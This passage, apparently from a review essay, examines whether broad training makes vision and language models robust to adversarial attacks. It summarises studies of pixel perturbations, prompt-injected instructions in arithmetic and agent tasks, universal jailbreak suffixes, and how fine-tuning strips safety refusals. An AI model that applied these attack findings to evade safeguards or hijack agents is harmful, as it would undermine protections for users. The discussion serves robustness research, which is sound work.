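Zimmerli and colleagues chose all these changes in advance and applied them to every model, without adapting them to any model's errors. Their results therefore show how models perform on a varied set of unfamiliar pictures. The researchers call for tests with gradient-based attacks to see whether the trends hold.

The results for DINOv2 suggest that more training data and larger models may not reduce the damage, since even the model most robust to fixed changes, such as blur, can be easy to break. *Beyond Classification* (2025) reports that DINOv2 copes well with blur, compression and the removal of colour, but that ordinary projected gradient descent severely reduces its performance. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) calls it "extremely vulnerable" to a white-box attack that changes its internal description of a picture without targeting a particular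 task.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compares broad and narrow training more directly. It tests zero-shot CLIP models and standard ImageNet classifiers of the same basic designs under attacks with the same limit of 8/255 on pixel changes. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the ImageNet classifier first and CLIP second. The gradient attack uses the model's weights, while the query attack estimates gradients from the model's outputs.

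| Design | No attack | Gradient attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.1 / 59.9 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 57.9 / 30.5 |
| ResNet101 | 76.2 / 62.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 57.5 / 36.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | 78.7 / 63.4 | 2.1 / 0.0 | 72.0 / 41.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.2 / 66.9 | 0.7 / 0.0 | 75.5 / 42.8 |

An attacker with access to the weights defeats both CLIP and the ImageNet classifiers almost completely, so their accuracy at this limit is too low to compare their robustness. The smallest change that causes an error is a more informative measure. In a separate white-box attack that searched for this change, its median size was four to ten times smaller for CLIP than for the ImageNet classifier of the same design.

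The query attack also did more damage to CLIP than to the ImageNet classifier, even allowing for CLIP's lower starting accuracy. It turned roughly half of CLIP's correct answers into errors with the ResNet50 design, compared with a quarter of the classifier's. A larger CLIP model, ResNet50x16, lost only about three in ten. Size therefore helped against the query attack, but the larger model's accuracy under the gradient attack was still zero.

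CLIP did better when the attacker built the changes on another ImageNet classifier and transferred them. In one such attack, the standard ResNet50 lost about 28 points and CLIP about 8, probably because the ResNet50 had more in common with the classifier used to build the attack.

CLIP is far ahead of the standard classifiers on sketches and paintings, but behind them on small pixel changes chosen to fool each model. This counts against the comparative version of the breadth hypothesis, which says that broad models are harder to attack than comparable narrow ones. But these models are not fully comparable, because the standard classifiers had trained on the exact task, while CLIP had to match pictures with descriptions of a thousand classes. CLIP was less accurate before the attack, and it may have chosen its correct answers by smaller margins. The standard transformers' high accuracy also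 suggests that they may have had some pretraining beyond ImageNet, so the ResNets are the safer comparison.

Wang, Jia and colleagues also printed the name of a wrong class on each picture. With the ResNet50 design, CLIP chose the printed class for 40% of the ImageNet pictures, while the standard classifier did so for 0.03%. This supports the view that CLIP's vulnerability to written words comes from its broad training with captions.

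### Larger language models on the same data

Researchers can vary a language model's size while holding its training data constant. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues did this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) with the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same collection of about 300 billion tokens. They turned ten of these models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, into classifiers by fine-tuning each on 20,000 examples per task. They also tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, pretrained on 18 trillion tokens.

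The six classification tasks were detecting spam, judging film reviews, choosing the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, choosing the more harmless one, checking whether two passwords match, and deciding which of two words is longer. The main attack added a ten-token suffix to the text. It worked much like the search for universal triggers, but built a new suffix for each text. Such a suffix can't change whether two passwords match. For the less clear-cut tasks, Howe and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that the right answers stayed the same.

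Size helped greatly on some tasks and not at all on others. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On comparing word lengths, size made no apparent difference. Results for Qwen2.5 were also mixed. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports that size helped unevenly against jailbreaks too. This pattern is consistent with Bubeck and Sellke's bound, which doesn't guarantee that a larger model will be more robust.

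The Pythia models differ in size but share the same pretraining data, so their results show the effect of size but not whether broader data help. Comparing Pythia with Qwen2.5 doesn't settle this either, because the two families differ in design and later training as well as in data. The fine-tuning could also have caused some of the weaknesses.

### Attack and defence with more computation

The attacker's spending had a much more regular effect than the model's size. Howe and colleagues describe it with a formula in which ρ is the success rate and κ is the computation spent on the attack:

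log₁₀[ρ / (1 − ρ)] = a × log₁₀(κ) + b

The fraction ρ/(1 − ρ) is the odds that an attack succeeds, and the slope a measures how quickly those odds rise with the attacker's computation. Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.5 and an attack succeeds 1% of the time. Using a hundred times as much computation would multiply the odds by 100^0.5, or 10, and raise the success rate to about 9%. Testing a model against attacks that use a fixed amount of computation can therefore make it look safe when an attacker who used more would break it.

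Howe and colleagues defended the classifiers with adversarial training, which means attacking a model, then training it to give the right answers on the attacked inputs. In each round, they created 200 new attacks against the current model and trained it on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attacks' success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more total computation, because each round required more.

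The protection depended partly on where the attacker put the added text. In training, attacks always put it at the end. When new attacks put it 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. When new attacks put it at the beginning, no model was reliably protected, whatever its size.

Howe and colleagues then measured how much computation an attacker needs to keep a success rate of 2% on spam as the defender uses more computation for adversarial training. At every model size, when the defender doubled its computation, the attacker needed less than double its own to keep that rate. The attacker therefore has the advantage if both sides keep doubling their computation and the model stays the same size. But with the same amount of computation used for defence, larger models took more computation to attack. If that trend continued far beyond the sizes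 tested, defence could eventually require less computation than attack.

### Adversarial training on a huge scale

Researchers have pushed adversarial training furthest on small pictures. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to sort CIFAR-10 pictures into ten classes, mostly using attacked versions of pictures made by image generators. Their best model, trained on 500 million samples, classified 73.7% of test pictures correctly under AutoAttack, up from the previous best of 71.1%. The attack could change each pixel's color values by at most 8/255 of their full range.

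They fitted the results of many training runs with a formula for the loss:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow, but E stays constant. Better artificial pictures lower both B and E. Even with unlimited perfect pictures, the formula predicts that accuracy under attack would level off at about 90%. Reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of the time. A more efficient training method could reduce the computation needed.

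Some attacks may explain the remaining 10% by changing what the picture shows. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the best model. By their answers, 727 no longer clearly showed the original object, and some appeared to show a different one. If people got all the other test pictures right, their average accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. With the 727 pictures removed, the model's score rises to 79.5%. Three people from one laboratory are a small sample, but the result shows that limiting pixel changes doesn't always preserve the right answer, at least on tiny pictures attacked through a robust model.

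All these extra pictures showed the same ten kinds of object, so they added little variety. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) increased both the number and variety of pictures by training a CLIP-type model from scratch on attacked pictures from DataComp-1B, a web collection of over a billion captioned images. They compared it with ordinary CLIP and with versions of CLIP fine-tuned on attacked ImageNet pictures using TeCoA or FARE. The attacks in the table were white-box, with a limit of 4/255.

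| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Car models, clean | Car models, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 79.4% | 0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 37.8% | 8.5% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 63.8% | 12.7% |
| Attacked web pictures from the start | 74.8% | 60.0% | 91.7% | 88.0% |

The advantage was greatest at telling similar cars apart, which requires details that mostly don't matter for ImageNet's classes. The new model got only 5% of satellite photographs right under attack. Wang, Xie and colleagues attribute its success to more diverse training data, and the large difference on cars fits that explanation. But the model was also larger and had far more adversarial training, including attacks with a limit of 8/255. Ordinary CLIP scored zero, so broad data without attacked pictures were not enough. Broader data may still help a great deal once training includes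 attacks, by protecting more kinds of picture.

### The missing experiment

A proper test of breadth would compare two models that differ only in how varied their training data is. For instance, researchers could train two image models on the same ten million animal photographs, adding 90 million more animal photographs for one and 90 million pictures of everything else for the other. They would then attack both models on animals, using each model's own gradients, the same number of steps and several limits on pixel changes. They would need to repeat the training several times to rule out chance, and to compare versions with similar accuracy on ordinary pictures, because the model trained on more animal photographs would probably classify animals better. A similar experiment with text could use models the size of the smaller Pythias.

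There appears to be no published experiment of this kind. In the closest one, *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) pretrained image classifiers on different selections of labelled pictures, then fine-tuned them to recognise animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. They measured robustness by comparing performance on photographs from new cameras with what performance on the cameras used in fine-tuning would predict.

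The number of pretraining pictures affected robustness much more than their variety or subject. Models pretrained on 5,000 pictures were no more robust than models without pretraining, while 25,000 already gave a clear improvement. With the total held at either 60,000 or 300,000, it made no difference whether the pictures covered four times as many classes or included four times as many examples per class. Including more varieties within each class, such as more breeds of dog, had no effect either. Pretraining only on inanimate objects gave the same robustness as pretraining only on animals, even though the final task was to recognise animals.

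This seems to conflict with Fang and colleagues' conclusion that diverse data were the main reason CLIP performs well on sketches and unusual photographs. The studies may have covered different ranges of diversity. Ramanujan and colleagues mostly varied the mix within ImageNet, whose pictures are nearly all photographs of one main subject, whereas Fang and colleagues compared ImageNet with the web. In one of Ramanujan and colleagues' tests, natural-looking pictures did give more robustness than ten times as many computer-generated fractals. Variety may therefore help mainly when it adds new styles and settings, not just more kinds of object. Neither group tested adversarial attacks, so even this sort of variety may do nothing against carefully chosen pixel changes.

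## Does longer reasoning protect a model?

Developers can also use more computation after training by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. KataGo's search works similarly, and more search made the program harder to beat with the ring attack, though never safe. A language model that reasons for longer can return to the original task, notice text that doesn't belong to it and recheck a doubtful answer. A suffix that pushes the model's first guess toward "no" might then leave its final answer unchanged. But the model can only correct itself if it still understands the task and perceives the input accurately.

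### Orders inserted into arithmetic problems

In *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training either on the attacks. Each prompt contained a sum, a multiplication such as 72 × 77, or a harder mathematics problem, along with a marked block of text that the model was told to ignore. The attacker could write anything in that block, and tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or the right answer times seven.

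The inserted text is an instruction to give a wrong answer, whereas CatAttack's is an irrelevant remark about cats. The prompt also specifies whose instructions the model should follow, unlike Golsefid's contradictory instructions. A model that answers 5,545 instead of 5,544 has evidently done the multiplication correctly and then followed the inserted instruction. The experiment therefore tests a model's ability to ignore an instruction more than its arithmetic.

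Zaremba and colleagues measured the model's effort by the computation it spent on reasoning, and the attacker's effort in a different way for each attack:

| Attack | Measure of the attacker's effort |
|---|---|
| Fill the block with examples of problems answered in the wrong way | Number of tokens |
| Have another language model write a message, see how it failed and try again | Number of attempts, up to 25 |
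| Use the model's weights to optimise "soft tokens", lists of numbers that take the place of word embeddings | Number of soft tokens and of optimisation steps |

Attacks with longer lists of examples succeeded more often, but for a list of any given length, the success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned more. This held for all three kinds of problem and all three wrong answers. When the attacker wanted seven times the right answer, the success rate rose before it fell, probably because a model that barely reasons can't do the extra multiplication. More reasoning also helped the model resist attacks from the language model that revised its messages.

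Longer reasoning was less effective against soft tokens, which are inputs that don't correspond to words. Without a size limit, they grew to more than 1,000 times the size of ordinary embeddings, and a few of them succeeded almost every time. When Zaremba and colleagues capped their size, more reasoning helped on nearly every task, but attacks with enough soft tokens still often worked at the highest levels of reasoning tested. An ordinary user can't type soft tokens, so this attack is stronger than most real ones.

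Wu, Xiang and colleagues found a similar benefit in open models (*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, 2025). They controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off or by adding the word "Wait" to make the model continue. QwQ-32B ignored inserted instructions about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% of the time with 16,000. They attribute the gain mainly to their prompt, which told the model not to follow instructions in the data. Zaremba and colleagues' arithmetic prompts had a similar rule. Both results show that reasoning helps a model apply a rule it has been given, but when an attack targets an ordinary question, the prompt usually contains no such rule.

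### Why reasoning helped less with pictures

Zaremba and colleagues also tested a version of o1 that accepts images on Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard chatbot. Those researchers had used several image models to design the alterations, which changed pixel values by up to 16 out of 255. With more reasoning, o1's error rate on the altered photographs fell only from 46% to 39%, while its error rate on the originals was around 10%. Reasoning also improved accuracy on the originals, so part of the gain probably came from better recognition in general. Nobody had tuned the alterations against o1, so an attacker with its weights could probably have caused more errors.

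In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation, the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, which holds that extra computation at answer time helps more when the training data better cover the components of the attacked input. A model can often handle a new combination of familiar parts. For example, if it has learned to follow instructions and has also seen attacked pictures, it may be able to follow an instruction about an attacked picture. If the pixel changes are unlike anything in its training, it misreads the picture and then reasons from the misreading.

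To test this, they compared three versions of LLaVA 1.5. The first has an ordinary CLIP encoder, and the second has one fine-tuned on attacked pictures with FARE. The third, Delta2, has an encoder trained on attacked web pictures from the start, and was also trained to answer questions about attacked pictures. Each model chose a label for the Attack-Bard photographs, either immediately or after writing a description. Two much larger models with ordinary encoders did the same task with a longer list of labels. The table gives accuracy in percent, first without the description and then with it.

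| Model | Original photographs | Attacked photographs |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ordinary encoder | 69.5 → 82.0 | 38.0 → 44.5 |
| LLaVA, FARE encoder | 61.5 → 71.0 | 56.0 → 65.5 |
| LLaVA, Delta2 | 62.0 → 72.5 | 62.0 → 73.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion parameters | 63.5 → 68.5 | 27.0 → 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 57.0 → 67.5 | 13.0 → 18.0 |

McDonald and colleagues stress that the gain on attacked photographs was statistically significant only for the two robust models. That is weak evidence of a difference between models, because LLaVA gained 13 photographs with the ordinary encoder and 19 with FARE. Stronger evidence is that all three ordinary models gained 4.5 to 6 points less on attacked photographs than on originals, while the robust ones gained at least as much. But Delta2 was as accurate on the attacked photographs as on the originals before it wrote anything, so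 the attack had already failed and the description helped as it would with any picture.

The same pattern appeared in InternVL 3.5, a real reasoning model with a 20-billion-parameter language model. Longer reasoning did little to protect it until its encoder was made robust with FARE. In one example, the robust version's reasoning mentioned a weevil's distinctive snout 28 times, while the ordinary version concluded there was no snout and answered wrongly.

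One result complicates the claim that already robust models gain the most from longer reasoning. When McDonald and colleagues limited the pixel changes in FARE training to 4/255, InternVL became more accurate on attacked pictures when it did almost no reasoning, but longer reasoning then helped little. They suggest that training had already achieved most of the possible improvement.

### What reasoning can't recover

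In another experiment, McDonald and colleagues had the three LLaVA models describe the attacked photographs, then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose a label from each description alone. More reasoning did not make Claude more accurate with the ordinary model's descriptions. For a photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, the ordinary model described an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" however long it reasoned. Delta2 described a black bird that might be a duck, and from that description Claude chose the wrong bird with little reasoning but the coot with more.

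A one-sentence description loses far more detail than an encoder does, so this exaggerates the problem for a model that sees the encoder's output directly. A good language model can also correct some errors. The larger LLaVA did so with the sticky notes because the encoder's output still contained information about the object. But computed pixel changes can damage that information, and reasoning can't restore it.

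*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) also suggests that the encoder matters. It reports that adversarial training of a complete model made it worse on both clean and attacked pictures when the encoder was ordinary, but helped when the encoder was already robust.

### Does the training data cover the parts of an attack?

If McDonald and colleagues are right, broad data help when they contain the components of an attack, and a wider range of subjects may not be enough. Llama and Qwen learned from enormous collections, but web photographs rarely contain pixel patterns computed to fool a model, while web text contains many orders, tricks and false claims. This may be why reasoning worked better against a message demanding the answer 42 than against altered pixels, though no experiment has tested that explanation.

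Like the breadth hypothesis, the idea is hard to refute without an independent measure of what the data cover. But McDonald and colleagues did test one prediction that could have failed. If the idea is right, less robust models should also benefit from longer reasoning when the pixel changes are smaller, because the changed images are then closer to the training data.

Researchers used projected gradient descent to alter pictures so that models would misname an object's shape, colour or texture. As a crude substitute for reasoning, they added a sentence stating the correct property and told the model to trust the text over the picture. With pixel changes of up to 64/255, repeating the sentence five times raised the average number of steps needed to break the FARE model only from 6.7 to 9.2. With changes of up to 16/255, the average rose from 18.8 to 27.2. For the Delta2 model at the larger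 limit, it rose from 25 to 63.

These results support the prediction, but a repeated sentence that gives away the answer is a poor stand-in for reasoning. Some of the larger changes also altered what the picture showed. To make Delta2 call a football a cube, the attack had to make the ball look cube-like, so "cube" was no longer clearly a mistake.

### When longer reasoning does harm

Longer reasoning isn't always better. OverThink prolongs it with a decoy task, and CatAttack also seemed to make responses longer. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that instead made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack, though the prompt worked less well on o1-preview. They also found that attacks succeeded more often when a model reasoned for unusually long at a given setting than when it reasoned for a typical time. They call deliberately causing such long reasoning "nerd sniping". The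 longest reasoning may also be a symptom of a model that was already confused and kept writing.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tried to determine whether longer reasoning causes errors or only accompanies them. They told each model that it had, for example, an apple and an orange, added up to five irrelevant mathematical statements, and asked how many fruits it had. The correct answer was always two. In one test, they asked for different amounts of reasoning. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew, so the extra reasoning itself seems to have caused errors. In the other test, they let models choose how long to reason and compared short answers with long ones. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. Its accuracy fell only in this second test, so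 its longer reasoning may have accompanied the errors without causing them.

The models often tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, which also causes errors on school problems that contain unneeded numbers. OpenAI's o3 was much steadier. Gema and colleagues also saw no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, including one with irrelevant sentences, so the harm is far from universal.

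Even when reasoning helps, distractions can greatly lower a model's score. *DAGGER* (2026) added distracting quantities to mathematics problems. Reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points, while ordinary models that wrote out their steps lost up to 41, but the reasoning models used about five times as many tokens. In *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026), misleading text written to resemble the question cut DeepSeek R1's score on a school mathematics competition from 76% to 41%, but cut gpt-oss-120b's only from 93% to 90%. Both models can reason at length, so that ability doesn't explain the difference.

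### Tests on models from 2026

In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report the closest replication on recent models. They inserted questions, some worded as commands, into documents and had a model translate or edit each document, or find names or count things in it. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model answered the inserted question. "Least" means reasoning was off or at its minimum setting.

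| Model | Least | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 26.0 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 8.6 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.6 | 17.7 | 14.6 | 12.7 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 45.5 | 46.6 | 45.2 | 32.4 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 | 20.7 | 17.6 | 14.0 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 17.6 | 14.6 | 12.2 | – |

GPT-5.4 shows the same pattern as the o1 models. The Claude models did slightly worse with a little reasoning than with none, and gained only a few points at the high setting. These figures aren't error rates, because a model can answer the inserted question and still do its task correctly. On the counting task, which is a better check, GPT-5.4's share of right answers rose from 53% with no reasoning to 86% at the highest setting. Some of that gain may come from better counting, since Hermon and colleagues report no scores for the same documents without the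 inserted text.

Longer reasoning protects a model less reliably against a false claim, which the model can reject only if it has the correct information. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) added one false medical statement to each multiple-choice question. With more reasoning, the attack success rate fell from 39.6% to 36.1% for GPT-5.4, but rose from 61.7% to 65.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 37.5% to 54.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Reviewers who checked a sample found that the original answer was still correct in only 84% of cases, so some answers counted as errors may have been right. Web search helped far more than longer reasoning, cutting the success rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 81.5% to 16.1% on a set of especially hard questions.

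Both studies used inserted texts that were fixed in advance. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) instead trained a language model to write instructions that hijack AI agents, and tested it on GPT-5.6 Terra. The attacks succeeded 19.4% of the time when Terra used low reasoning effort and 17.6% when it used high effort. With ten tries, the success rate was 48.4% at low effort and 43.6% at high effort.

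## Do attacks on capability test the claim better than jailbreaks do?

The best-known evidence that broadly trained models are easy to break comes from jailbreaks rather than attacks on accuracy. A jailbreak counts against the breadth hypothesis only if broad training taught the model to refuse.

### What universal jailbreak suffixes showed

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, found short suffixes that made chatbots comply with many different harmful requests when added to the prompt. They built the suffixes on small open models, then tried them on commercial models whose weights they didn't have. The table gives the percentage of 388 harmful requests that each model complied with, counting a request if any of several suffixes worked.

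| Model | Without a suffix | With the suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% |

People cite these results against the breadth hypothesis because the models had some of the broadest training of their time, yet a suffix of a few odd-looking words changed their behaviour on hundreds of requests. The suffixes also worked on models from several companies. Zou and colleagues suggest that some weakness of this kind may be normal in language models trained on similar sources. If so, training models on the same web data would spread the problem instead of fixing it.

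The figures for the GPT models may be unusually high, because one of the open models used to build the suffixes was trained on ChatGPT's responses, and attacks transfer more easily between two models when one was trained on the other's responses. Suffixes also seem to transfer less well to newer models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested suffixes with a slightly different goal, hijacking AI agents. Universal suffixes built on Qwen3-4B succeeded 47.5% of the time on that model and 36.0% on the larger Qwen3-32B, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those two models might still fail against a suffix built using their own responses.

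### Is refusal only a thin layer?

A language model learns to refuse harmful requests mostly in post-training, from a much smaller and less varied set of examples than it saw in pretraining. A jailbreak may therefore show only that post-training was weak.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how much this later training changes. They took 330 harmful requests with harmful answers already written out. At each token of an answer, they compared the next-token predictions of a safety-trained model with those of the pretrained model it came from, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

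D = Σᵥ p(v) × ln [ p(v) / q(v) ]

Here p(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token v, q(v) is the probability from the pretrained model, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose an answer can start with only two tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a helpful reply. If the safety-trained model gives the refusal token 95% and the pretrained model gives it 5%, D is about 2.65. If both models give the same probabilities at a later token, D is zero there.

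D was much higher for the first few tokens than for the rest in both Llama-2 and Gemma, so safety training had mostly changed how the models begin an answer. Qi and colleagues also found that a pretrained model hardly needs safety training once its answer has begun with a refusal. The pretrained Llama-2-7B normally gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answer with a stock refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Safety training can therefore reduce harmful answers just by teaching the model to open with an apology, while leaving the rest of its behaviour almost unchanged.

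Llama-2's safety training was easy to undo. Six steps of further training on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. The models tested were small and date from 2023 and 2024, and developers may have made refusals harder to remove since then.

If refusal is fragile because models learn it late and from few examples, teaching it earlier and more widely should help. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Beyond Safe Data*. They pretrained small language models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. For one version, they inserted a short verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after every passage of about a hundred words, and continued this in post-training. Another version learned to give these verdicts only in post-training.

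The version that had practised throughout recognised 91% of unsafe responses at 1.7 billion parameters, compared with 80% for the version that had started late. Jailbreaks also succeeded less often against the first version at every size tested, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. When attackers fine-tuned the models on harmful examples, the habit soon disappeared from the version that had started late but lasted longer in the other.

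The underlying web text was the same, so the breadth of pretraining can't explain the difference. The versions differed in how widely the safety behaviour had been trained. This supports the view that jailbreaks exploit thin safety training. It also gives some support to the breadth hypothesis, since behaviour trained across many kinds of text was harder to break. But the more robust version was also trained on far more examples, and their number may matter more than their variety. Its protection also depended partly on the developer controlling any later fine-tuning. Without that control, attacks after harmful fine-tuning succeeded 79.5% of the time instead of 7%.

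*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) found that suffixes built for one harmful request often worked on other harmful requests in only one of four models, and attributes this to insufficient safety training.

### How breadth can create the gap

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offers two explanations for jailbreaks, and neither gives a reason to expect broader pretraining to help.

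Wei and colleagues call the first cause of jailbreaks "competing objectives". Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing goes against what the model learned from the other two kinds of training. Wei and colleagues argue that adding data or parameters won't fix this, because the problem comes from the conflict between the goals.

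The second explanation is "mismatched generalization". A jailbreak is possible wherever a model can understand an input but its refusal training doesn't work on it. Pretraining uses much more varied data than safety training, so the model can understand more kinds of input than its refusal training covers. Broader pretraining widens this gap unless safety training broadens to match.

Wei and colleagues saw this happen between two OpenAI models. They wrote 32 harmful requests in a common text encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe mainly because it couldn't read them, and 91% of its responses were too confused to count as either refusals or compliance. GPT-4 could read them, and it complied with 34%. GPT-4 was less vulnerable to two popular role-play prompts. Each made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with 97% of the requests, but they worked on GPT-4 only 75% and 50% of the time. Wei and colleagues couldn't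 inspect the training of either model, so their explanation rests on which attacks worked.

Jailbreaks are poor evidence about the breadth hypothesis if they work because models are trained toward conflicting goals and can interpret inputs that their safety training missed. An observation counts against a hypothesis only when it would be less likely if the hypothesis were true. Even if broad training made every skill it taught perfectly robust, both causes would remain, and jailbreaks would still work.

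Jailbreaks are direct evidence against some people's expectation that a finished chatbot will become robust in every respect, including in what it refuses, as its training data grow. They are only weak evidence against the narrower claim that broad training makes models hard to fool at the things it teaches.

### How well does a jailbroken model do its task?

A jailbreak is useful to an attacker only if the model then does the forbidden task competently. Wei and colleagues likewise write that jailbreaks are meant to bring out unsafe capabilities "rather than cause model errors". They didn't score the answers for accuracy, but two later papers did.

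Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, so that they could check the answers after a jailbreak. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

The jailbreak tax is the fraction of its original accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken, where the jailbroken accuracy counts only questions the model answered. If a model gets 90% right originally and 60% when jailbroken, the tax is one third. Some jailbreaks had almost no tax, but others that substantially changed the wording around the question cut accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. So a jailbroken model doesn't always perform well, although an attacker can choose a method that keeps most of its ability.

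Jailbreaks seem to reduce capability less in stronger models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a paper from Anthropic, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and gave them multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its original score, while Claude Opus 4.6, using the most reasoning, lost 7.7%. The strongest jailbreak against Anthropic's own safeguards lowered Opus's score by only 2%.

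Much of the tax came from the difficulty of reading the request. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 disguised the question with a cipher, and the weaker models often failed to decode it. Models also lost more on questions that need several steps of reasoning. Across all models, the loss was 21.8% on the set that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the set that needed the least.

These losses don't come from capability attacks, because nobody chose the jailbreaks to produce wrong answers. The high scores don't show that the models' scientific ability is robust either, because the attackers wanted that ability to keep working.

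### What would a direct test need?

A direct test of the breadth hypothesis has to attack a behaviour the model learned from broad training. The question must have a right answer that the attack leaves unchanged, and the attacker must adapt to the target. Testing the comparative version of the hypothesis also requires an equally thorough attack on a similar model with narrower training.

Jailbreaks fall short on the first condition and can almost never meet the last. A narrowly trained model may have no harmful knowledge to withhold. If it never gives a dangerous answer in chemistry, it may not know any chemistry.

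Capability attacks can in principle meet all the conditions. They also avoid a difficulty raised in *Position* (2025), which argues that research on attacks against language models has made little progress. *Position* argues that these attacks are harder to define and evaluate than the older attacks that make small changes to images, partly because a general-purpose model isn't designed for any single, well-defined task. An attacker who picks one task with a checkable answer, such as solving an equation, doesn't have to define correct behaviour for the whole model.

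Capability attacks are also much closer to the Go results that made the breadth hypothesis plausible. To imitate a jailbreak in Go, researchers could fine-tune KataGo to lose to beginners, then find an opening that makes it play at full strength. This would show a weakness in the fine-tuning, not in KataGo's skill at Go. Wang and colleagues instead made KataGo lose at Go even though all its training was aimed at winning.

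The researchers who beat KataGo had picked it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, so they concluded that many other AI systems were probably vulnerable too. Trying to make a language model misread a sentence or miscalculate a sum tests this conclusion on skills that the model's training covered.

### Objections to relying on capability attacks

Zou and colleagues argue that jailbreaks are the clearer test. Adding words to a document may change how a classifier should label it, but in theory no added words should make it acceptable to produce harmful content. They suspect that earlier researchers made less progress partly because they attacked text classifiers, where they had to make sure their changes didn't alter the correct label.

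This is a good objection to the SNLI results, where adding "nobody" to the front of a sentence can turn it into a denial. It has little force against pixel changes that leave a fox looking like a fox, or a suffix added to a question about whether two passwords match. Jailbreak success is also hard to measure because, as Nikolić and colleagues point out, judging whether a harmful answer is any good takes expertise that language models used as judges may lack.

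A more serious objection is that many capability attacks also exploit a late, narrow stage of training. The SNLI models learned their shortcuts from one dataset. Jev's weakness may come from being trained to give answers in a particular form. Reasoning models get much of their mathematical skill from training that follows pretraining, so a wrong answer in algebra doesn't necessarily count against the broad data. Capability attacks and jailbreaks therefore differ partly in degree. Reading and recognising objects depend more on broad pretraining than refusal does, but few language models reach users without further training.

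CLIP avoids this problem when people use it without fine-tuning, but its failures could come from its training objective, which rewards it for reading printed words. This probably explains why a handwritten label can make CLIP misidentify the object beside it. It explains the pixel attacks less well, because they also work on ordinary classifiers trained on category labels.

Even if CLIP's training objective caused all of its fragility, the strong version of the hypothesis would still be wrong, because broad data would not have made up for a bad objective. The comparative version would be harder to judge, because CLIP might have been even more fragile if it had been trained with the same objective on a narrower range of pictures.

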